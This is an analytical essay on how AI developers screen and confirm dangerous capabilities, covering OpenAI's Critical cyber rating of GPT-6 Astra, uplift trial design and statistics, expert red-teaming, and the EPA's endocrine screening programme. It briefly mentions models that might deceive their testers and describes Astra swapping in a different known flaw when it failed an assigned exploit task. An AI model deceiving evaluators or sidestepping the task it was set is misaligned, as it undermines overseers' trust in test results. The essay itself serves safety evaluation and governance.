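Most of these remedies require a decision in advance. A fixed rule still applies when a launch is a week away, and an outsider can check whether the company followed it. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar case for preregistration, in which testers write down their methods and scoring before they begin so that they can't adjust the criteria to suit the results. But it warns that testers often discover flaws in an evaluation only while running it, so a rigid plan can commit them to a bad test.

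OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance but then applies what it calls "holistic judgment", which takes into account how sound the tests were. For Astra, it ran four biology tests for the High level and counted refusals as correct answers. Astra beat the threshold on three and missed it on the fourth, a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, where it scored 45% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI rated the model High. A rule that required beating any one threshold would have given the same rating, but a rule that required beating all four would have cleared the model. A developer that chose between those rules after seeing the scores could have justified either rating.

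A sensible compromise is to let testers use their judgement to add a deep study, but not to cancel one that a rule requires. If they think a high score is misleading, they should have to run a better test of the same ability before setting the score aside. This will produce some unnecessary studies, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to include too many models.

### Proceed, wait or treat the model as dangerous

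According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing benchmark scores takes days, while a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings are worrying. A trial like the eight-week virus-construction study takes months. Meanwhile, the developer can release the model as planned, hold it back, or release it with the safeguards a dangerous model would need.

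Suppose a study takes three weeks and the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer expects to offer it for a year, with any harm spread evenly over that time, so three weeks carry 3/52 of the expected loss. Temporary safeguards prevent 90% of the harm and cost $20 million a year if the model is actually safe. Each week of delay costs $5 million. The expected costs of the three weeks, in millions of dollars, are then:

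| Yearly loss if the model is dangerous | Release as planned | Release with safeguards | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5.8 | 1.6 | 15 |
| $10 billion | 58 | 6.8 | 15 |
| $100 billion | 577 | 59 | 15 |

Releasing with safeguards is the cheapest option until the possible loss reaches about $24 billion, above which waiting is better. Releasing as planned is never the cheapest option here, though it would be for a model much less likely to be dangerous.

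The example assumes the safeguards already exist. A developer that has to invent them during the study may have to wait, which is why OpenAI's framework has staff start on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. The example also assumes the developer can withdraw the model. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so even a short release exposes the public to the whole loss.

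Developers can also release a model to a few trusted partners, or limit how much each customer may use it. The Frontier Model Forum considers these measures low-risk when the concern is misuse by people with few resources, since such misuse usually requires wide access to cause harm. The measures offer much less protection when the model might act on its own, deceive its testers or be stolen, because those dangers begin during development. In those cases, the developer has to change how its own staff train and use the model.

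### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to do this in August 2026. In response to the Hugging Face incident, it had already paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks to make its research systems more secure. Separately, tests over a few days showed large gains in coding and hacking by Astra, a model that hadn't been involved in the incident. Overnight on 6–7 August, OpenAI concluded from these tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the same day.

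OpenAI paused Astra activities that failed to meet stricter security rules, such as those requiring isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads and its largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. It was moving safety research to the new systems first.

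OpenAI's framework was unclear about what the company had to do at this stage. It requires a halt for Critical models and calls for extra safeguards for any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. A model that the company merely couldn't rule out as Critical doesn't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. OpenAI was thus working out its strictest safeguards while handling the first model that might need them. A testing programme should define "not ruled out" as a separate status, with its own obligations, before a model reaches it.

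The benchmark evidence was strong but flawed. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and tries to turn each into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. A perfect score doesn't measure how far a model's ability exceeds the test. Contamination may also have inflated this score, since Astra could have learned about these published flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

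OpenAI handled the doubtful score well by building a replacement test instead of discarding the result. The new test used 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data cutoff. OpenAI found that Astra could run its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it can't have memorised from published reports. In a separate test of breaking through software barriers like those in OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one.

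The most important evidence came from tests supervised by OpenAI's experts. They gave Astra a goal, source code, standard tools and up to 64 subagents, but no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page from controlling the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In the other published test, Astra found a flaw in an operating system and used it to turn an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

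OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after first raising the possibility, and released it on 3 September with the most advanced hacking abilities limited to selected testers. Although training restarted before the declaration, OpenAI was already applying its stricter rules, so the formal decision probably changed little in practice.

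An outside assessment, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges against real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the seven in the hardest group, Elite. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's successful browser attack was run with the content sandbox switched off.

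The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI's experts let Astra spend 41 hours on one browser, and a single success there proves it has the ability, even if it failed elsewhere. But one way to meet the Critical definition is to break into "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has described only two such successes from its expert tests. It withheld the products' names because they may still be vulnerable, which is reasonable but means outsiders can't check the results. The browser attack better fits the other way to meet the definition, which is to carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI was probably right to call Astra Critical, though the public evidence depends heavily on a test that nobody outside the company can repeat.

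### Precautionary ratings in 2025

OpenAI initially had a suspicion about Astra and reached a finding before release. In two well-known 2025 cases, developers added safeguards and released their models without such a finding.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which makes a model harder to misuse for weapons and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed this protection, but its policy applied the standard to any model that it hadn't shown to be far enough below the threshold, as well as to models that had reached it. Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that work on the safeguards began when its most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them.

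In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user, High in biology and chemistry. That rating means a model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but it activated the matching safeguards anyway, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests.

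In both cases the company had evidence of rising ability but had not confirmed that the model was past the threshold. At first, not every new model received the precautionary rating. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together, it applied the lower ASL-2 standard to Sonnet 4 but not to Opus 4. The precautionary rating soon became routine at OpenAI, which used almost the same wording for GPT-5 as it had for ChatGPT agent a month earlier.

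### When the screen flags nearly every model

By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It first released a model with that rating two months later. In August 2026, it updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna and treated both as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

A screen that flags everything provides no information. If 60% of new models are dangerous and the screen flags every new model, a flagged model has a 60% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. The developer could save the cost of the screen and apply the safeguards to every model.

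The deep study can then test whether the High safeguards work, identify which steps of an attack the model makes easier, or check whether the model has reached the next threshold, Critical. It no longer has to establish whether the model needs High safeguards, because the model will get them anyway. To begin preparing for the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists on what still keeps a model from reaching Critical capability and how to test for it.

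Developers also need a harder screen that separates models again. OpenAI retired the two automated tests it had used for High cyber ability because models had become too good at them. Some of the replacements may not last long either. One tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99% of its problems when given four attempts at each, which leaves almost no room to detect a better model. Irregular's Elite challenges leave plenty of room, but there are only seven, too few for a precise estimate. A model able to solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

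The cut-offs for a new screen are uncertain too. OpenAI introduced three tests for Critical biological ability with Astra and said it was difficult to set an indicative threshold for each. It relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Such estimates are acceptable at first, but the developer needs deep studies to learn whether a model that passes the threshold can do what the experts feared.

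### Whether acting first removes the reason to confirm

Many people regard precautionary ratings as prudent. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. Waiting for proof would expose the public to a possible danger while the study runs, and a false alarm often means only that the model refuses some requests.

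The counterargument is that a developer loses its reason to find out whether the model is dangerous. If a study shows that it is, the safeguards stay as they are. If the study shows that the model is safe, the developer can relax the safeguards, but that justifies the cost of the study only if they are a serious burden. The two-cut-off rule leads to the same result, since under it the developer skips the study when danger is likely enough.

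OpenAI's record in biology gives this argument some support. In September 2026, 14 months after ChatGPT agent, the company was still treating Astra as High "precautionarily", and said that laboratory uplift studies might change the conclusion. It had already run some of these studies, but it could keep releasing models without an answer. It settled the question of Astra's cyber ability much faster, because that uncertainty was delaying training and release, which gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to resolve it.

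Precaution also relies on safeguards that outsiders struggle to judge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the standard for High safeguards doesn't make clear how much assurance is enough. Another commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, argues that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met the security part of the standard. The public has to trust the company if it can't check either the danger or the safeguards.

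For any single model, adding safeguards before a confirmatory study is still usually right, because temporary safeguards do much less harm than a missed catastrophe. But if no study follows, developers never learn how many of their flagged models were dangerous, so they can't improve the cut-offs in their tests. They can avoid this by deciding on protection and confirmation separately: they would add the safeguards immediately, label the model "not ruled out" instead of "High", and commit to a date for a confirmatory study. They wouldn't need a study for every release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running the most expensive studies periodically and applying the results to representative models, so a single study could settle the status of several flagged models.

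## Designing and paying for the deep study

A deep study is worth paying for only if it measures something the screen does not. The screen measures how well a model does on tasks that a computer can run and mark. The deep study should test whether people can complete a long, realistic job with the model, and whether they would have completed it without the model. This requires human participants, a control group that works without the model, and enough time for people to make mistakes and recover from them.

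An uplift trial can provide all of these. Expert red-teaming is quicker and lets specialists explore abilities for which nobody has designed a trial, but it usually lacks a control group.

### Designing an uplift trial

Designers start with the attacker they are worried about. Zhang recommends describing that attacker by six attributes before any evaluation begins: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trial about a lone amateur should recruit beginners and give them weeks to work, while one about a state weapons programme would need teams of specialists, and few organisations could recruit enough of them.

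The designers also have to choose one route to harm out of many. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

Researchers can't readily recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals instead. These participants' skill with AI matters a great deal. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. In the eight-week virus-construction trial described earlier, Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants four hours of training in using AI before randomly assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. The trial therefore measured what lightly trained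 novices can do, which may be less than what practised users could do.

The control group usually has internet access without AI. This is becoming harder to arrange because search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues gave the control group laptops and blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 people still reported using AI occasionally. Such leaks mean a trial needs more people. Suppose a model raises success from 5% to 15%, but a fifth of the control group secretly use it. The control group's success rate rises to 7%, the measured difference shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the trial needs about 70% more people to detect it.

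*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. If the AI alone does as well as people using it, the participants may only be passing on its answers. Adding this condition costs little for tasks on a computer, but a laboratory task would require a robot.

The model can also change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to fix the model version. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as they came out, including GPT-5 with about 12 of the 39 sessions left. This is closer to real life, but the result applies to that summer's leading models as a group and can't be attributed to any one of them.

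*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that is safe, representative of the threat, objectively scored and rarely completed without AI. It also recommends dividing the task into segments, so that someone who fails one stage can still attempt the next and testers can learn where people get stuck.

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try, but the people who score the results don't need to know. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants worked under code names. Two couriers with no part in the design or analysis collected their samples, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them.

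Finally, the researchers should preregister the main outcome, the statistical test and the smallest effect that would worry them. Hong and colleagues preregistered their trial but later relaxed the success criterion for one task, because they had given participants too little material to meet the original. They made this change before learning who had been in which group.

### How many participants

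Suppose 5% of people complete the task without the model, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. This chance is the trial's *power*. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each arm (group) is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 5% and 15%, the formula gives (0.832 + 0.352)²/0.01, or about 141 people per arm. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 435, because halving the difference divides the bottom of the fraction by four.

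| Rise in success rate | 80% power, 5% significance | 95% power, 5% significance | 95% power, 0.5% significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 49 | 80 | 123 |
| 5% to 15% | 141 | 231 | 354 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 | 719 | 1,097 |

These numbers are per arm, so a two-arm trial needs twice as many people. When successes are rare, researchers should use an exact test, which requires somewhat more people.

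Published advice on statistical power and significance levels conflicts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95% power at the 5% significance level, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a 0.5% level for new causal claims, which guards against false alarms. A study with 141 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% at the 5% level, but only about a 50% chance at the 0.5% level. The stricter level may suit a researcher claiming that AI makes people more skilled, but it is a poor choice for a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards.

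*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern. A trial designed to detect an increase that large is fairly cheap, at 80 people per arm. But it could easily miss a smaller effect that would also be alarming, such as a model tripling the number of people able to make a biological weapon.

The required sample size also depends on the control group's success rate. Detecting a 10-percentage-point rise with 80% power takes about 74 people per arm if nobody succeeds without AI, 141 if 5% do, and 392 if 45% do. This supports the advice to pick a task that people rarely complete unaided. But if the task is so hard that both groups fail, the trial provides little information.

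The main problem for Hong and colleagues was that far fewer participants succeeded than they had planned for. They planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, which would have required about 75 people per arm. Experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies. A pilot with ten people would have had about an even chance of producing no successes, so its results could hardly have distinguished a task that 7% of people can do from one that nobody can.

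### What a negative result rules out

If ten people use a model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. A control group adds its own uncertainty. A trial with 20 people per arm has only about a 7% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, so it would probably find no significant difference even if the model tripled the success rate.

A developer that wants to clear a model should therefore set a limit on acceptable uplift in advance, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. Hong and colleagues' main result is compatible with up to a 2.6-fold increase, so it would meet a threefold limit but not a twofold one. If the model has no effect, a study needs about 235 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out even a 5-percentage-point rise from a 5% base.

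More common outcomes provide more information. In the same trial, 69% of people with AI kept cells growing in the laboratory, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one. The trial is decent evidence against very large uplift from mid-2025 models for lightly trained novices.

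The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a negative result may reflect the study's design rather than the model's limits. It helps to ask whether each flaw made participants more or less likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory, the materials and clear goals, all of which a real attacker would have to find. People who fail with that help would probably fail without it, which strengthens a negative result. The short training and eight-week limit weaken it, because an attacker might practise for a year.

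A large enough trial can rule out a stated amount of uplift for a stated kind of user, and that is enough for some release decisions. It cannot show that a system is safe in general. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Smaller trials, including the developers' own

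Most uplift studies are smaller than the one by Hong and colleagues. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants, and some had fewer than 20.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had about three days to complete a common, harmless procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could do without that help.

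Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the studies will be too small. They would rather collect detailed observations of how AI helps or misleads people. Watching people revealed details that a success rate would have hidden. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button their equipment didn't have. Such observations help designers choose better tasks and safeguards, but ten people can't provide enough evidence to show that a model is safe.

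Developers often have participants write a plan rather than carry one out. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an Anthropic trial of this kind. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no uplift trials for the other six developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

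Grades give more information about each person than a pass or fail does, so small groups are less of a problem here. But with nine people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large.

A later Anthropic trial also compared two models, Claude Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6, in a virology exercise. *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per attempt, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6.

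*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the source of the fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier, also relied on few people for some of its tests. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, so even a large number of answers would come from only ten people.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, the developer gives specialists a helpful-only version of the model and asks them to develop dangerous scenarios with it. The specialists then rate the model's help on a fixed scale. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). A separate scale measured whether the resulting plan was feasible.

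The biology experts gave a median rating of 2, the score for a model that saved them meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it 0. When experts disagree this much, the choice of experts can determine the result. A developer should therefore use several experts per field and have the same people rate the previous model, as some of Anthropic's biologists did.

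Anthropic also ran a 16-hour exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. If the generalists did as well as the specialists, that would suggest the model can replace scarce expertise. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

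Five teams are too few to settle the question. Even if both specialist teams had taken the top two places, there was a one in ten chance of that happening by luck. In this exercise, finding no difference is the worrying result, so a small sample makes a false alarm more likely.

Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but such self-reports are a poor substitute for a control group. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

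Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, points out that this conclusion depends mostly on weaknesses red-teamers saw, such as poor strategic judgement and unoriginal ideas. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these weaknesses may be worse in the version the red-teamers used than in the ordinary model, in which case the study may have understated the danger. The margin was probably already thin, since Anthropic had called the same conclusion about the earlier Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

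### Testing each model or testing periodically

Hong and colleagues began their trial on 26 June 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that four leading developers released major new models within 25 days in November and December. Anthropic and OpenAI each released another on 5 February. By the time the results were published, every model the participants had started with was out of date.

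Developers can save time by starting the study before a model is finished. Anthropic's red-teamers, for example, generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1. This works if the final version isn't much stronger, which developers can check by repeating the screen. But starting early saves only weeks, and a large trial takes months.

This is one reason to prefer the periodic studies that the Frontier Model Forum suggests. The Forum doubts that its most expensive kind of study is feasible or even informative for every model, and Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art.

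The case for periodic studies, rather than one for every release, rests mostly on statistical power. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year and can afford 870 participants. A single trial with 435 people per arm would almost certainly detect a rise in success rate from 5% to 15%. If the developer instead ran ten trials with about 43 people per arm, each would have at most a one in three chance of detecting the same rise.

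Whether a result carries over depends on its direction. If a study shows that a model gives novices dangerous help, a stronger successor very probably does too, and the developer can add safeguards without repeating the study. A reassuring result carries over only if several things remain true:

- The later model is no better at any ability that matters for the attack, including narrow ones that general benchmarks miss.
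- It has no new tools or modalities that could help.
- Its users are no better at getting help from AI than the trial's participants were.
- The attackers of concern have no more time, money or training than the study assumed.

The third condition can fail even if the developer changes nothing, because people keep getting better at using AI. A reassuring result should therefore have an expiry date, like the screening results discussed earlier. The first condition will often fail too, since the main reason for a new study is usually that models have become stronger.

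*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes extending old results to stronger models by fitting an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passes a set limit. This is a good long-term goal, but an equation with five benchmarks needs results from well over five comparable trials, and the existing trials mostly use different tasks. Hong and colleagues also found little uplift from models that already beat experts on biology benchmarks, so the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift may be weak or change suddenly.

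A more practical step is to include the previous trial's model as an extra arm in the next trial. Suppose the same model raised success 1.2-fold last year and 1.6-fold this year. If both estimates are precise, the increase must come from the users or the conditions, because the model hasn't changed. Without that arm, researchers would credit the whole increase between trials to the newer model. The developer has to keep the old model available, which Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also want for other reasons.

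### Who pays and who runs the study

Published costs are rare, but Hong and colleagues' trial allows a rough estimate. Its 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would be about $570,000, not counting staff, laboratory space and equipment. Pay for a similar trial with 435 people per arm would be about $3.2 million.

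No single developer has much reason to spend that much on a result that helps all of them, so it makes sense to share a trial. Four separate trials with 141 people per arm need 1,128 participants, while one trial of four models with a shared control group needs 705. Hong and colleagues reduced the number of groups further by giving one group access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the result can't be used to clear any single company's model.

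Part of the study's funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, so the AI industry helped pay for a test of its own products. The other funders were Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their plans publicly and analysed the data without knowing who had used AI. These are good protections, but the advisory board that authorised publication included one representative each from the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. Someone has to check that a paper doesn't help attackers, but it would be better if nobody with a financial interest in the result took part in that check.

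Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers didn't expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns. If studies that find large uplift are the most likely to go unpublished, the public evidence will look too reassuring. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that researchers register sensitive studies confidentially with government AI institutes, so that officials at least know that a study exists and what its authors planned.

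Few organisations can run a laboratory trial, which requires a suitable laboratory, safety training, harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials and approval from an ethics board. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that US research without federal funding may not legally require ethics review, but they recommend it anyway. Outside researchers also depend on the developer for a helpful-only model, so the developer can prevent a study by refusing access.

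If a developer runs the study itself, the Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who test the model from those who build it, and possibly from those who decide on its release. This helps, but all of them still work for a company that wants to sell the model. For a study that might clear a model, it is better for developers to pay into a common fund and for an independent group to run the trial. The contract should guarantee the group access to the model and the right to publish, and both sides should sign it before anyone knows the results.

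## Throughput: what happened in the EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program

The EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) is a well-documented example of a tiered programme that stalled. Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that mimic, block or otherwise interfere with hormones. In 1996 Congress told the EPA to test all pesticides for such effects, and thirty years later the EPA still has not reached a decision on most of them. The main problem was throughput, the number of chemicals that the EPA could get through the tiers each year.

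### Two tiers for tens of thousands of chemicals

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 gave the EPA three years to start a screening programme for chemicals that act like estrogen. On the advice of an expert committee, the EPA extended the programme to cover androgens (male hormones), thyroid hormones, effects on wildlife, and chemicals other than pesticides. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls* (2011), the committee estimated that 62,000 chemicals would need screening, not counting polymers too large to affect hormones.

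The design dates from 1998. Tier 1 tests whether a chemical can interact with one of the three hormone systems, and Tier 2 tests whether the interaction causes harm and at what dose. A negative Tier 2 result overrides a positive Tier 1 result.

Tier 1 consists of 11 tests, five on cells or biological material and six on live animals. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023) lists which of them computer models can now replace:

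| Tier 1 tests | What they detect | Replaceable by a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Estrogen receptor binding, estrogen receptor activation, uterus growth in rodents | Estrogen activity | Yes, all three |
| Androgen receptor binding | Androgen activity | Yes |
| Steroidogenesis, aromatase | Changes in how much hormone cells make | No |
| Hershberger test in male rats | Androgen activity in a living animal | No |
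| Puberty in male rats, puberty in female rats | Androgen, estrogen and thyroid effects | No |
| Fish reproduction, frog metamorphosis | Effects on wildlife | No |

Manufacturers pay for the full set of Tier 1 tests, which is estimated to cost from several hundred thousand dollars to about $1 million per chemical. The top of that range is about the price of the brain-development study described earlier, which regulators treat as a confirmatory test. Tier 1 was therefore closer in cost to a confirmatory study than to a screen. At $1 million each, putting 62,000 chemicals through Tier 1 alone would cost $62 billion.

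A screen saves money only if it costs less than the deeper studies it avoids. The EDSP's first tier flagged about a third of chemicals, so to save money it had to cost less than about two-thirds as much per chemical as Tier 2.

### Thirteen years before the first test order

The law required validated tests, so the EPA had to show that each one gave reliable and relevant results in different laboratories. It expected validation to take two years at most. After the EPA missed the 1999 deadline, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In a 2001 settlement, the EPA agreed to use its best efforts to validate nearly all of Tier 1 by the end of 2003, but it did not finish until October 2009.

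One example of the delays is the test for binding to the estrogen receptor, which the EPA hoped to validate using published data. An expert panel found the data insufficient and asked for a study in several laboratories. Some laboratories then produced unreasonable results, equipment failed, and contract problems arose. Between 2003 and 2009, the EPA postponed the completion date nine times, by 54 months in total but never by more than a year at once.

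The EPA told the Inspector General that validation is unpredictable and that the agency had worked at least as quickly as similar programmes elsewhere. Both claims may well be true, but they don't excuse the forecasts. After three or four delays in a row, the EPA could have used its actual pace to estimate when validation would finish, and Congress would have learned years earlier that the plan needed more money or fewer tests.

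The EPA's advisers wanted it to choose the first chemicals to test by combining evidence of exposure with evidence of hazard, and to accept public nominations. The EPA instead chose them by likely exposure alone, because the fast tests meant to supply hazard data weren't ready. It left out nominations to keep the first round simple.

This was a reasonable way to try out new tests. A list of suspected endocrine disruptors would have contained few harmless chemicals, so it would have revealed little about false alarms. But it meant the EPA used its limited capacity on chemicals it had no particular reason to suspect. The results also don't show how common endocrine disruptors are among pesticides in general, because widely encountered pesticides may not be typical.

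The final 2009 list had 67 chemicals. *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (Cowles and Dix, 2015) counts 762 test orders, because many companies made the same chemical. For 15 of the 67, companies cancelled the pesticide or left the pesticide market instead of producing data. An expensive screen can therefore lead companies to withdraw products without anyone learning whether they are dangerous.

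### What happened to the 52 that remained

In June 2015 the EPA published its conclusions on the other 52 and recommended Tier 2 tests for 18 of them, or 35%. Seventeen needed wildlife studies, and one needed only a human health study. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021) reports that by early 2021 the EPA had ordered human health studies for two pesticides and no wildlife studies.

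The EPA made less progress on a second list of chemicals. Congress had told it to publish the list by October 2010 and to issue 25 test orders a year from it. The EPA published the list, with 109 chemicals, in June 2013. Nearly eight years later, it had issued no test orders from the list.

Meanwhile, the EPA had begun to re-examine the Tier 1 results with a different method, one that had not gone through public comment or outside scientific review. A draft proposed that no more wildlife studies were needed. The Inspector General objected that changing the criteria after seeing the data could look biased, particularly since the EPA was re-examining only the 17 pesticides it had flagged for wildlife tests, not the 35 it had cleared.

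That objection is strong even if the new method was better. Re-examining only the flagged chemicals can remove false alarms but can't find missed dangers, so it can only reduce the number of chemicals going on to Tier 2. A fair test of the new method would have applied it to all 52 chemicals.

The herbicide DCPA is an example of the harm that can result when an in-depth study is late. The EPA lists it among the chemicals needing a Tier 2 thyroid test, which compares effects on adult animals and their young. The EPA had already demanded such a study in 2013 as part of its ordinary review of the herbicide, with results due by January 2016. The manufacturer delivered it in August 2022, after the EPA threatened to suspend sales. The study found thyroid effects in fetuses at doses that didn't affect their mothers. In August 2024 the EPA suspended DCPA by emergency order, a power it hadn't used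 for almost 40 years. Farmworkers had continued to be exposed to the herbicide for more than eight years after the study was due.

### Why it took so long

Validation explains most of the delay before 2009 but little of what came later, when the Tier 1 tests were ready.

The cost and slowness of Tier 1 were probably the main technical cause. In 2012 the EPA began moving towards robotic tests and computer models because, it told the Inspector General, the first round had used so much time and money and so many animals. The switch was sensible, but the EPA had in effect stopped using the slow screen years before the fast one could replace it. By 2023 it had validated replacements for only 4 of the 11 tests.

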